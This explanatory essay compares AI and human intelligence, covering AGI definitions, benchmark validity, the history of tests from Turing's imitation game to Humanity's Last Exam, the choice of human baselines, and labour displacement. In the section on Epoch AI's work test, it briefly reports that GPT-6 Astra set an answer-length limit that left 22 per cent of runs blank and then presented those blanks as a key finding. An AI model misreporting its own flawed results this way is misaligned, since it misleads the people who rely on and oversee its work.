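# Measuring AI Intelligence Against Human Intelligence, and Whether Labour Displacement Is a Valid Proxy

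## What "as intelligent as a human" can mean

People have compared machines with human minds for as long as computers have existed. Companies now use the comparison to sell their systems, and governments are considering rules that depend on it. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then answer questions, write code or operate a computer on a user's instructions. Some experts say these models have reached human level, and others say they remain well below it. Both groups can cite measurements, and much of the disagreement arises because those measurements record different things.

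GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to the solver. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on fast ways to find a short network linking a set of points, contains two theorems based on ideas developed in discussions with Astra. Latent.Space's launch-day newsletter, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth and depth of ability, had arrived.

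In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Astra ordinary work from their own employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra's output met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for a human employee, tying with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for the best score, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models under study. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which consists of long professional workflows, Astra passes 42.6 per cent of 122 public tasks, and the leading model passes 45.9 per cent.

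People disagree in the same way about a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, ran a single copy of it on scheduling, packing and similar problems that remained open after years of effort on commercial software. It outperformed the software, taking an average of 30 minutes per problem. That same month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's employee standard.

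All of these results can be true at once. Whether they make Astra as intelligent as a human depends on which of four things "intelligent" means.

### Four meanings of intelligence

"As intelligent as a human" can mean having each human mental ability, such as memory, reasoning and perception, to a human degree. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors defined AGI this way in 2025, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Their definition requires a separate test for each ability, so the result is a profile rather than a single verdict. By this definition, a system with no lasting memory falls short even if it gets its work done by keeping notes in a file.

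Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead defines AGI by results, as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (quoted in Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI*, 2026), regardless of how the system does them. Measuring this takes a large and varied set of tasks, with human scores on the same tasks for comparison. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at the laboratory separated how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A chess program performs very well, but over a very narrow range.

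Any measure of intelligence based on task performance depends on which tasks are chosen. Even the ranking of two models can change with the choice. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers only intellectual tasks done on a computer and requires a system to match most human experts at most of them. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. It produced a business plan that would have impressed Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, if a team of MBA students had submitted it at the end of a semester. It also built a poetry course that was accurate but joyless, and did not identify the joylessness until Mollick pointed it out.

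François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, rather than how well it performs. If one person plays a card game well after three hands and another needs three million to play equally well, a performance test scores them the same, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Measuring intelligence this way requires novel problems and some account of how much preparation the solver had, because a developer can raise a system's skill with enough practice data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved 24 per cent of the private problems. Astra's 99.9 per cent on the newest version in the series is an enormous advance, but how much of it reflects efficient learning depends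 on how much related practice went into the model, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

The remaining meaning is the ability to do paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The natural way to measure this is to give the system real commissions and have people judge the results as a client would. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects, and the best score reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was 15.8 per cent. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would go further and test whether employers hire the system without knowing it is an AI. However, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid work and found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to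 show that AI could take over a whole profession.

Some definitions of intelligence do not refer to humans. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The four meanings above are the ones commonly used to compare AI with people, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same systems. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, testing it against several families of definition with evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim under the performance definition but not under the mental-ability or learning-efficiency definitions. Under the paid-work definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did the scoring, and the systems have since improved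 a great deal, but the definitions can still give different results because they measure different things.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap between them came from asking a different question about the same technology.

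### Benchmarks, proxies and validity

Researchers cannot directly measure a machine's intelligence in any of these senses, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They treat the score as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the property its makers say it measures.

School grades work in the same way. A university that wants applicants with mathematical ability cannot see the ability, so it looks at the grade. The grade also depends on other things, such as coaching, a lenient examiner or an easy paper. As a rough model, write

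grade = a × ability + b × everything else,

so that

change in grade = a × change in ability + b × change in everything else.

The university observes only the left-hand side. It can infer a change in ability only if *a* is well above zero, so that ability affects the grade, and the last term is small, so that other factors have little effect.

Each condition can fail by itself. A pupil who already gets full marks may keep improving for years without any effect on the grade, which means *a* has dropped to zero. Benchmarks reach this point, which researchers call saturation, when the best systems score close to the maximum, as with Astra's results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. The opposite failure occurs when a pupil drills on past papers and the grade rises by more than the ability. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train AI to a benchmark in the same way, and compare this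 to schools coaching teenagers for the SAT, the American university entrance test.

A proxy can also rank systems correctly while mismeasuring how well each one performs. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to grade freelance projects in place of people, and tuned it until it agreed with human graders on older models. On two newer models, the judge's success rates were 17.9 and 18.8 per cent, while human graders found 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models almost exactly as people did. Such a judge can help show which of two systems is better, but it is a poor guide to how close either is to a professional.

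Another difficulty is that an exam can be a fair proxy for competence in humans but a poor one in machines. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, passed the US bar exam. A later analysis, described in One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, lowered its estimated rank from the 90th percentile of test takers to the 69th, still a clear pass. The exam is useful for people because those who pass usually have other skills that a lawyer needs and the exam doesn't test, such as following a case for months or calming an anxious client. There is no reason to assume that a language model that passes has those skills too.

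### Two kinds of training

The meaning of a score also depends on how the system acquired its skill, and OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on two kinds of training in particular. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable. Prediction loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen before.

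Reinforcement learning normally comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and much of programming.

Prediction loss closely tracks progress in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's task scores without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so prediction loss and task scores can give different estimates of how much a model has improved. Heavy training on tasks with checkable answers may help explain why Hong and colleagues found models stronger at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needs judgement, although their test did not examine the cause.

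### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to do paid work might measure it by what happens to jobs instead of by test results. People often confuse four economic ideas when they do this, and the example of a translator's job shows how the ideas differ.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If a translator's job consists of ten tasks, including drafting, checking terminology, revising, and agreeing terms with clients, and AI could help with eight, exposure is 80 per cent. Task automation is the use of AI to do a task the worker used to do, such as writing the first draft. The translator still has a job, but spends more of it revising. Augmentation is the increase in what the worker gets done. With machine drafts to work from, the translator might finish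 4,000 words a day instead of 2,000.

Labour displacement is a fall in human employment or hours because machines do the work, compared with what would otherwise have happened. It depends on something that the other three leave out, the amount of translation that customers want:

translators needed = words ordered per day ÷ words per translator per day.

An agency with orders for 20,000 words a day needs ten translators at the old speed and five at the new one. If lower prices raise orders to 40,000 words a day, it needs ten again, and at 60,000 it needs fifteen. Exposure, automation, augmentation and the AI's ability are the same in all three cases.

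The words "compared with what would otherwise have happened" matter just as much. Suppose that without AI the agency's orders would have grown to 30,000 words and its staff to 15. If it now handles 40,000 words with its original ten people, AI has displaced five translators even though nobody has lost a job.

Published figures seldom include that comparison. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on freelance earnings, cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million projects on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Translation postings fell by 20 per cent, but postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so part of the drop in translation may have causes other than machine translation. Demand can also shift rather than disappear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, the company's own research with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related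 projects.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, according to a report on their working paper in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). They also found that education, job history and client ratings became weaker predictors of who got hired in those categories, while the posted hourly rate became a stronger one. A translator in such a market could keep every client by charging less, but the lost income would not appear in a count of displaced workers.

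## How the tests have changed since 1950

Judging machines by their effect on jobs is a fairly recent idea. For most of the past 75 years, people have judged them with tests, the best known of which is a conversation.

### The imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, Turing argued, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine unintelligent. A conversation can turn to almost any subject, so a machine would need very broad abilities to pass.

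Turing also predicted that by about 2000, a computer with storage for around a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine could meet this modest target by fooling three interrogators in ten.

No machine passed Turing's test by the date he had predicted. From 1990 the American inventor Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in a half-hour conversation involving sound and images. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that no program had yet won even the smaller $25,000 prize. In 2014 organisers from the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed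 the test by fooling 10 of 30 judges. This met Turing's figure, but the cover story excused the program's poor English and gaps in knowledge, and few researchers were impressed. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "stupid chat bots" had managed to do well at the test.

Language models did much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators spoke to one player at a time and judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations, compared with 67 per cent for real people. The same researchers, Jones and Bergen, then ran the harder version, in which the interrogator compares a person and a machine directly, for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays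 people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator, with both conversations side by side on the screen and a five-minute limit. They analysed 1,023 games.

Every language model received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, plus background such as recent news. In some games it also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops, mostly replies in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much about the world. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

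The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human, as a percentage of games. Guessing would give 50.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

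Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the actual human. They picked it about half as often without the persona. The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch.

Turing's forecast sets a lower bar than 50 per cent. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama meet it across the two groups, because interrogators identified the person only 64 and 62 per cent of the time. But ELIZA misses it by just seven points, so coming close is weak evidence of intelligence. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the person because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

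Jones and Bergen argue against crediting the pass to whoever wrote the persona prompt, since programmers wrote ELIZA's lines too and a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They also reject the idea that the model won on style alone, since in each game it had to seem more human than a particular real person. A bigger problem for the test is that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they were based on a player not knowing something, so a model had to hide its knowledge to do well. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not measure intelligence directly.

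### Chess

Chess avoids this problem because a player cannot win by seeming human. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close.

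In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined around 200 million positions a second on purpose-built hardware and scored them with rules its engineers had refined with the help of grandmasters. It could not have done any other task, even playing draughts, without new programming. AGI still seemed several decades away when MIRI looked back about 15 years later.

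Newell's group had recognised that a machine might play chess superbly using a method as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, and so explain nothing about the mind. They saw no sign of such a method at the time, but fast search turned out to be very close to what they had described.

### Coffee and a college degree

Some researchers responded to narrow programs by demanding that a machine cope with surroundings its designers had not seen. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the remark into a test in 2012. The robot must find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and look for the coffee in the cupboards. Goertzel also proposed a harder test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as other students do and earns a degree.

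Both ideas are hard to turn into a measurement. Müller and Ayesh (2012) argued in *Revisiting Turing and His Test* that an intelligent system has to act successfully in an environment its designers could not fully predict, but that a more complex and changeable environment is harder to build a benchmark on. Goertzel's tests do not specify how many kitchens the robot must manage or which degree it must take, so it would be hard to say when a system had passed. Language models now do well in many university-level exams, but exams are only part of what a student does.

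Preparation could also defeat the purpose of the coffee test. MIRI compares the test to self-driving cars, which an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken as proof of general intelligence. Google got its car to work partly by mapping almost every road in detail beforehand. Similarly, a company could train its robot in thousands of American kitchens, so that an "unfamiliar" house would resemble those it had trained in.

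Brooks proposed two tests meant to prevent this. In one, a robot looks after an ageing person at home for years and adjusts as that person grows frailer. In the other, an AI planner designs a hospital dialysis ward on the assumption that no such ward has ever existed, so there is nothing to copy. Both tests are much closer to jobs than to exams, and they would take far longer to run.

### Images and sentences

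Most researchers chose tests that were easier to score, using large sets of questions with known answers. In the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and got credit if the right label was among their five best guesses. The usual human baseline came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then got 5.1 per cent of 1,500 images wrong. In February 2015 a Microsoft system achieved an error rate of 4.94 per cent.

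These systems were less reliable than the figure suggests. ImageNet programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on new photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had found one likely reason for mistakes of this kind. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin texture, typical ImageNet programs answered "elephant", while people went by the shape and answered "cat". Texture is a good guide to the label in ordinary photographs, so a program could score well without learning much about shape.

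Language researchers had a similar experience with GLUE, a set of nine tasks released in April 2018. Models passed its human baseline in about 14 months. One of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but Tom McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on it often predicted that a sentence followed if it reused the other's words. Such a model would label "the doctor paid the actor" as following from "the doctor was paid by the actor". On examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models did far worse than guessing. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, had already been released by then, and models passed its human baseline in January 2021.

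### Exams

By this time researchers were also giving language models exams like those people take. MMLU, released in September 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. GPT-3, then the leading model, got 44 per cent, where guessing would give 25. MMLU's makers estimated that experts answering in their own fields would get about 90. Google's Gemini Ultra reached that level in December 2023 by combining 32 attempts at each question. GPQA, released in November 2023, has science questions that skilled non-experts mostly got wrong even with access to the web. Within ten months, OpenAI's o1 beat people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, the test's hardest section.

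| Benchmark | Release | Human baseline | Machines reach it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge | 2010 | 5.1% error | February 2015 | about 5 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 points | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 points | January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% (estimate) | December 2023 | 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 69.7% | September 2024 | 10 months |

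Computers took about four decades after Newell's remark to beat the world chess champion. The time they take to match the human baseline on a new test has since become far shorter, though it has not fallen steadily. MMLU lasted longer than GLUE partly because its baseline was an estimate for experts, whereas GLUE's came from ordinary people doing online piecework. GPT-3 already scored higher on MMLU than ordinary people, who got about 35 per cent, when the test came out.

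Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was built because MMLU was saturated, with models scoring above 90 per cent (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Phan, Gatti and colleagues first presented the exam in January 2025, in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that leading models could not answer. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 were difficult enough for the models of the time that they went on to human reviewers, and the final public exam has 2,500 questions (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*, official leaderboard).

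This method guarantees low scores at first. The organisers excluded questions that the leading models answered correctly, so the single-digit results of early 2025 partly reflected that selection, and some of the later rise would have come from any new model with different weaknesses. Scores have still risen fast. In April 2025 the best result on the questions without images was 18.57 per cent, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. The top score on the official leaderboard, which covers the full exam, is now 54.8 per cent, plus or minus about two points.

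Other sites list higher scores. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first, at 64.7 per cent. Differences in test conditions may explain part of the gap. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, the official leaderboard does not let models use tools, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of models that can search the web or run code.

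Errors in the official answers may also put a perfect score out of reach. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that answers such a question correctly loses the mark. The organisers have since released a corrected version, which they keep updating, and a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond is also available. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 led on that set with 68 per cent. It scored 78 per cent on the reasoning questions and 58 per cent on the knowledge questions, so it lost more marks for missing facts than for poor reasoning. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved ahead of it (Artificial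 Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

### Moved goalposts or poor proxies

Machines have now passed most of these tests, but people still disagree about whether machines are intelligent. Some AI researchers blame the critics, who they say decide, as soon as a machine can do a task, that it never needed intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now known as the AI effect, in her 1979 history of the field. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet.

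Chess is the best historical evidence for this. Before 1997, serious researchers called it the core of human intellect, but afterwards people commonly described Deep Blue's play as mere calculation. Modern imitation games offer subtler evidence. Turing imagined interrogators setting arithmetic and chess problems, but Jones and Bergen found that their interrogators asked about feelings and daily life. They suggest that people came to see social skill as distinctively human once computers had mastered logic. The AI effect has also become more plausible as systems have become more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, and a critic could fairly call its method a trick. A single language model can now hold a conversation, pass a law exam and prove a new theorem, and it is much harder to attribute each of these abilities to a separate trick.

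The other explanation is that the tests were poor proxies because a machine could pass them using methods that did not carry over to other tasks. The evidence for this is more specific. Researchers who tested systems on material just outside ImageNet and GLUE found failures that a person with the same score would be very unlikely to make. Many of the objections also came before the machines succeeded, so repeating them afterwards is not moving the goalposts. Newell's group raised the possibility of a trick to chess 39 years before Deep Blue's win, and philosophers were arguing in the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled for the imitation game to work. Scale Labs states on the leaderboard that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not alone suggest AGI.

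Today's best models still show some of this pattern, but it is weaker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models get 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they have to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants, their average falls to 85.8 per cent. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is 80 points. Questions about images account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the exam may not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Even so, a person who could answer graduate physics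 questions would hardly ever get the mug question wrong.

The poor-proxy explanation therefore fits the tests up to about 2020 better, because each of them has a known shortcut. It explains less of the dispute over current models, which generalise widely and whose remaining failures have more to do with reliability. Critics who never name a result that would change their minds can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. They can answer the accusation by naming such a result before the next model comes out.

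Test makers have been moving away from exams. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index because it was saturated, and added a test based on office projects that would take several weeks. The original HLE is now on the company's list of legacy tests, along with a mathematics competition from 2025 and a harder version of MMLU (Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*), and HLE-Diamond makes up only a tenth of the index. High scores have also been poor predictors of performance in ordinary work. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of capabilities were among the six that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's test. Since 2025 researchers have increasingly measured the length of the tasks a system can finish, its performance on paid work and, most recently, its prediction loss.

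## Choosing which humans to compare with

Whether an AI outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. On the MMLU exam in 2020, GPT-3 scored higher than ordinary people but less than half of the MMLU paper's estimate for experts.

### Which people

Companies rarely specify which humans they mean when they define AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that the humans in the OpenAI, Google and Microsoft definitions could be the best person at each task, someone picked at random, an average across humanity or many people working together.

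Researchers often choose whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, instead try to compare AI with everyone alive. They start with questions from school and reasoning tests that have published success rates. A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language. They define a question's difficulty as

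level = −log_B(p),

where *p* is that share and *B* is a base estimated from the data. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. The team checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of a whole sample, and the best version made only small errors. But nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so the last step relies on the language model's estimates.

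Other researchers set a minimum level of education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. In a Google DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call for a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They argue that real-world tasks draw on abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and through formal education.

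A group can also score differently from its members. In *Humanity's First Exam*, four people independently answered the original question in each of the 136 families, and their individual accuracy was 90.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than a typical participant, scoring 97.8 per cent on a single try across the whole exam. But Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four people got right, so a majority vote would have scored 100 per cent and beaten the model.

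The filter created that advantage, since voting would have helped little on the 315 candidate questions. Individuals were right 80.3 per cent of the time on those questions, and at least three of the four people were right on 79.7 per cent of them. Discarding the questions that people found hard also raised the individual score by about ten points.

### The percentile levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they match or outperform, rather than using a single human standard.

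| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system has a level for each task, so Deep Blue is at level 4 for chess and the modern chess program Stockfish is at level 5. To be a "Competent AGI", a system must reach level 2 on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think level 2 fits many existing definitions of AGI, but that OpenAI's definition is closer to level 4. Two people could therefore agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

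The word "skilled" makes a large difference to an AI's rating. Suppose that 10 adults in 100 can program and that an AI programs better than five of those ten. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers, which makes it Competent. But it also programs better than the 90 adults who cannot program, so it would be at the 95th percentile of all adults and would count as Expert. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means fluent, literate adults.

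They do not say which tasks a general system must do, or how many, although they expect the required share to be very high. Aguilera Briones criticises the scheme for not specifying how human percentiles translate into levels. A current system might be at the 99th percentile on one task and the 30th on another, so its overall level depends on how the results are combined.

### How many people

Even a well-chosen group gives an uncertain baseline if it is small. Suppose 20 people take a test and average 70 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) of 15 points. Another 20 people from the same population would probably have a slightly different average. The usual estimate of that uncertainty is

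standard error = 15 ÷ √20 ≈ 3.4 points,

95% interval = 70 ± 2.09 × 3.4 ≈ 70 ± 7 points.

The standard multiplier for a sample of 20 is 2.09. The population's average could plausibly lie anywhere from 63 to 77, so we can't conclude that an AI that scores 74 is better than the average person. It would take 57 people with the same average and spread to bring the margin below four points. That margin still wouldn't include uncertainty in the AI's own score, which can change from one run to the next.

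A larger sample does not correct for recruiting the wrong people. If all 20 participants are psychology students, testing 2,000 more of them would only give a more precise estimate for psychology students.

Estimating a percentile takes even more people. If 12 of the 20 scored below 74, the AI is at the 60th percentile of the sample, but its percentile in the population could be anywhere from about 39 to 78. The sample therefore cannot show that the AI has reached level 2 on the DeepMind ladder. It is also far too small to identify the 99th percentile, since each person makes up 5 per cent of it.

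Now suppose that we compare the AI only with the best of the 20. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the top score in a group of that size will average about 98. The AI's 74 is far below that, and even a 90, well above the average person's score, would lose.

This standard also rises with the number of people tested. With the same average and spread, the best of two people would score about 78 and the best of five about 87, so "the best human" means little unless we know how many people were tested. The top score is also often partly luck, so the same person might do worse on a second test. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to match the highest human score on every ability, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

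This problem arises in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI with experts at designing machine-learning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each of eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is good evidence that it beat the experts they recruited. But they calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it cannot show how the model would have compared with the best of 20 experts per task.

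### Time, pay, practice and tools

The same people can also look much more or less capable depending on how researchers test them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 AI models on the same 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers. People answered 66.9 per cent correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0 per cent when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

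Answer format made a similar difference. When the team restored the original answer options to 192 of the questions, most of which had offered more than two choices, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and the models' scores fell by 18 to 26. A human score on a two-option test therefore can't be fairly compared with the score of a model that had to choose among five options.

Participants in Kang and colleagues' study could not zoom in, which matters for V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. The published human score on V\* is 98.95 per cent, but these participants scored only 60.6 per cent on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited viewing time. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. They recommend letting people zoom in on such tests, or stating that the display limited the human score.

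Pay and practice affect how hard people try and how well they understand the task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field first. The experts then had the same limits as the AI on computing and elapsed time, and the same AI assistant to write and run their code. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while Opus 5.5's cost $282. The researchers think AI might do much better if its attempts had the same budget as the experts'. A weaker model that loses to experts with equal computing time might therefore win with an equal budget.

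Careless mistakes can also lower a baseline. In *Humanity's First Exam*, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence missed a letter or added one. Better pay or a chance to check their work might have prevented these mistakes, but an employer comparing AI with real staff might want to count them.

Equal access to tools does not always make a test fair or informative. Kelly and colleagues banned calculators, web search and AI for people, and gave the models no tools. Burnell and colleagues also recommend equal access, but point out that a history quiz stops testing memory once the taker can search the internet. Developers can also give a model advantages other than tools. Gemini Ultra, for example, had 32 attempts at each MMLU question, which people do not get in an ordinary exam.

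### A moving human standard

Tools also change the human standard over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, calls human performance a "moving target" because technology and education make people more capable. If people may use any tool, they could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and having it do the task.

The report avoids this by fixing the date. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median person of today on most cognitive tasks. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), the comparison is with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts could not use 2010 technology to build an ASI that would do the work for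 them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this partly because people who use AI well might still improve the system's performance long after it could outperform them working without it. The definition would then set a much higher bar for ASI.

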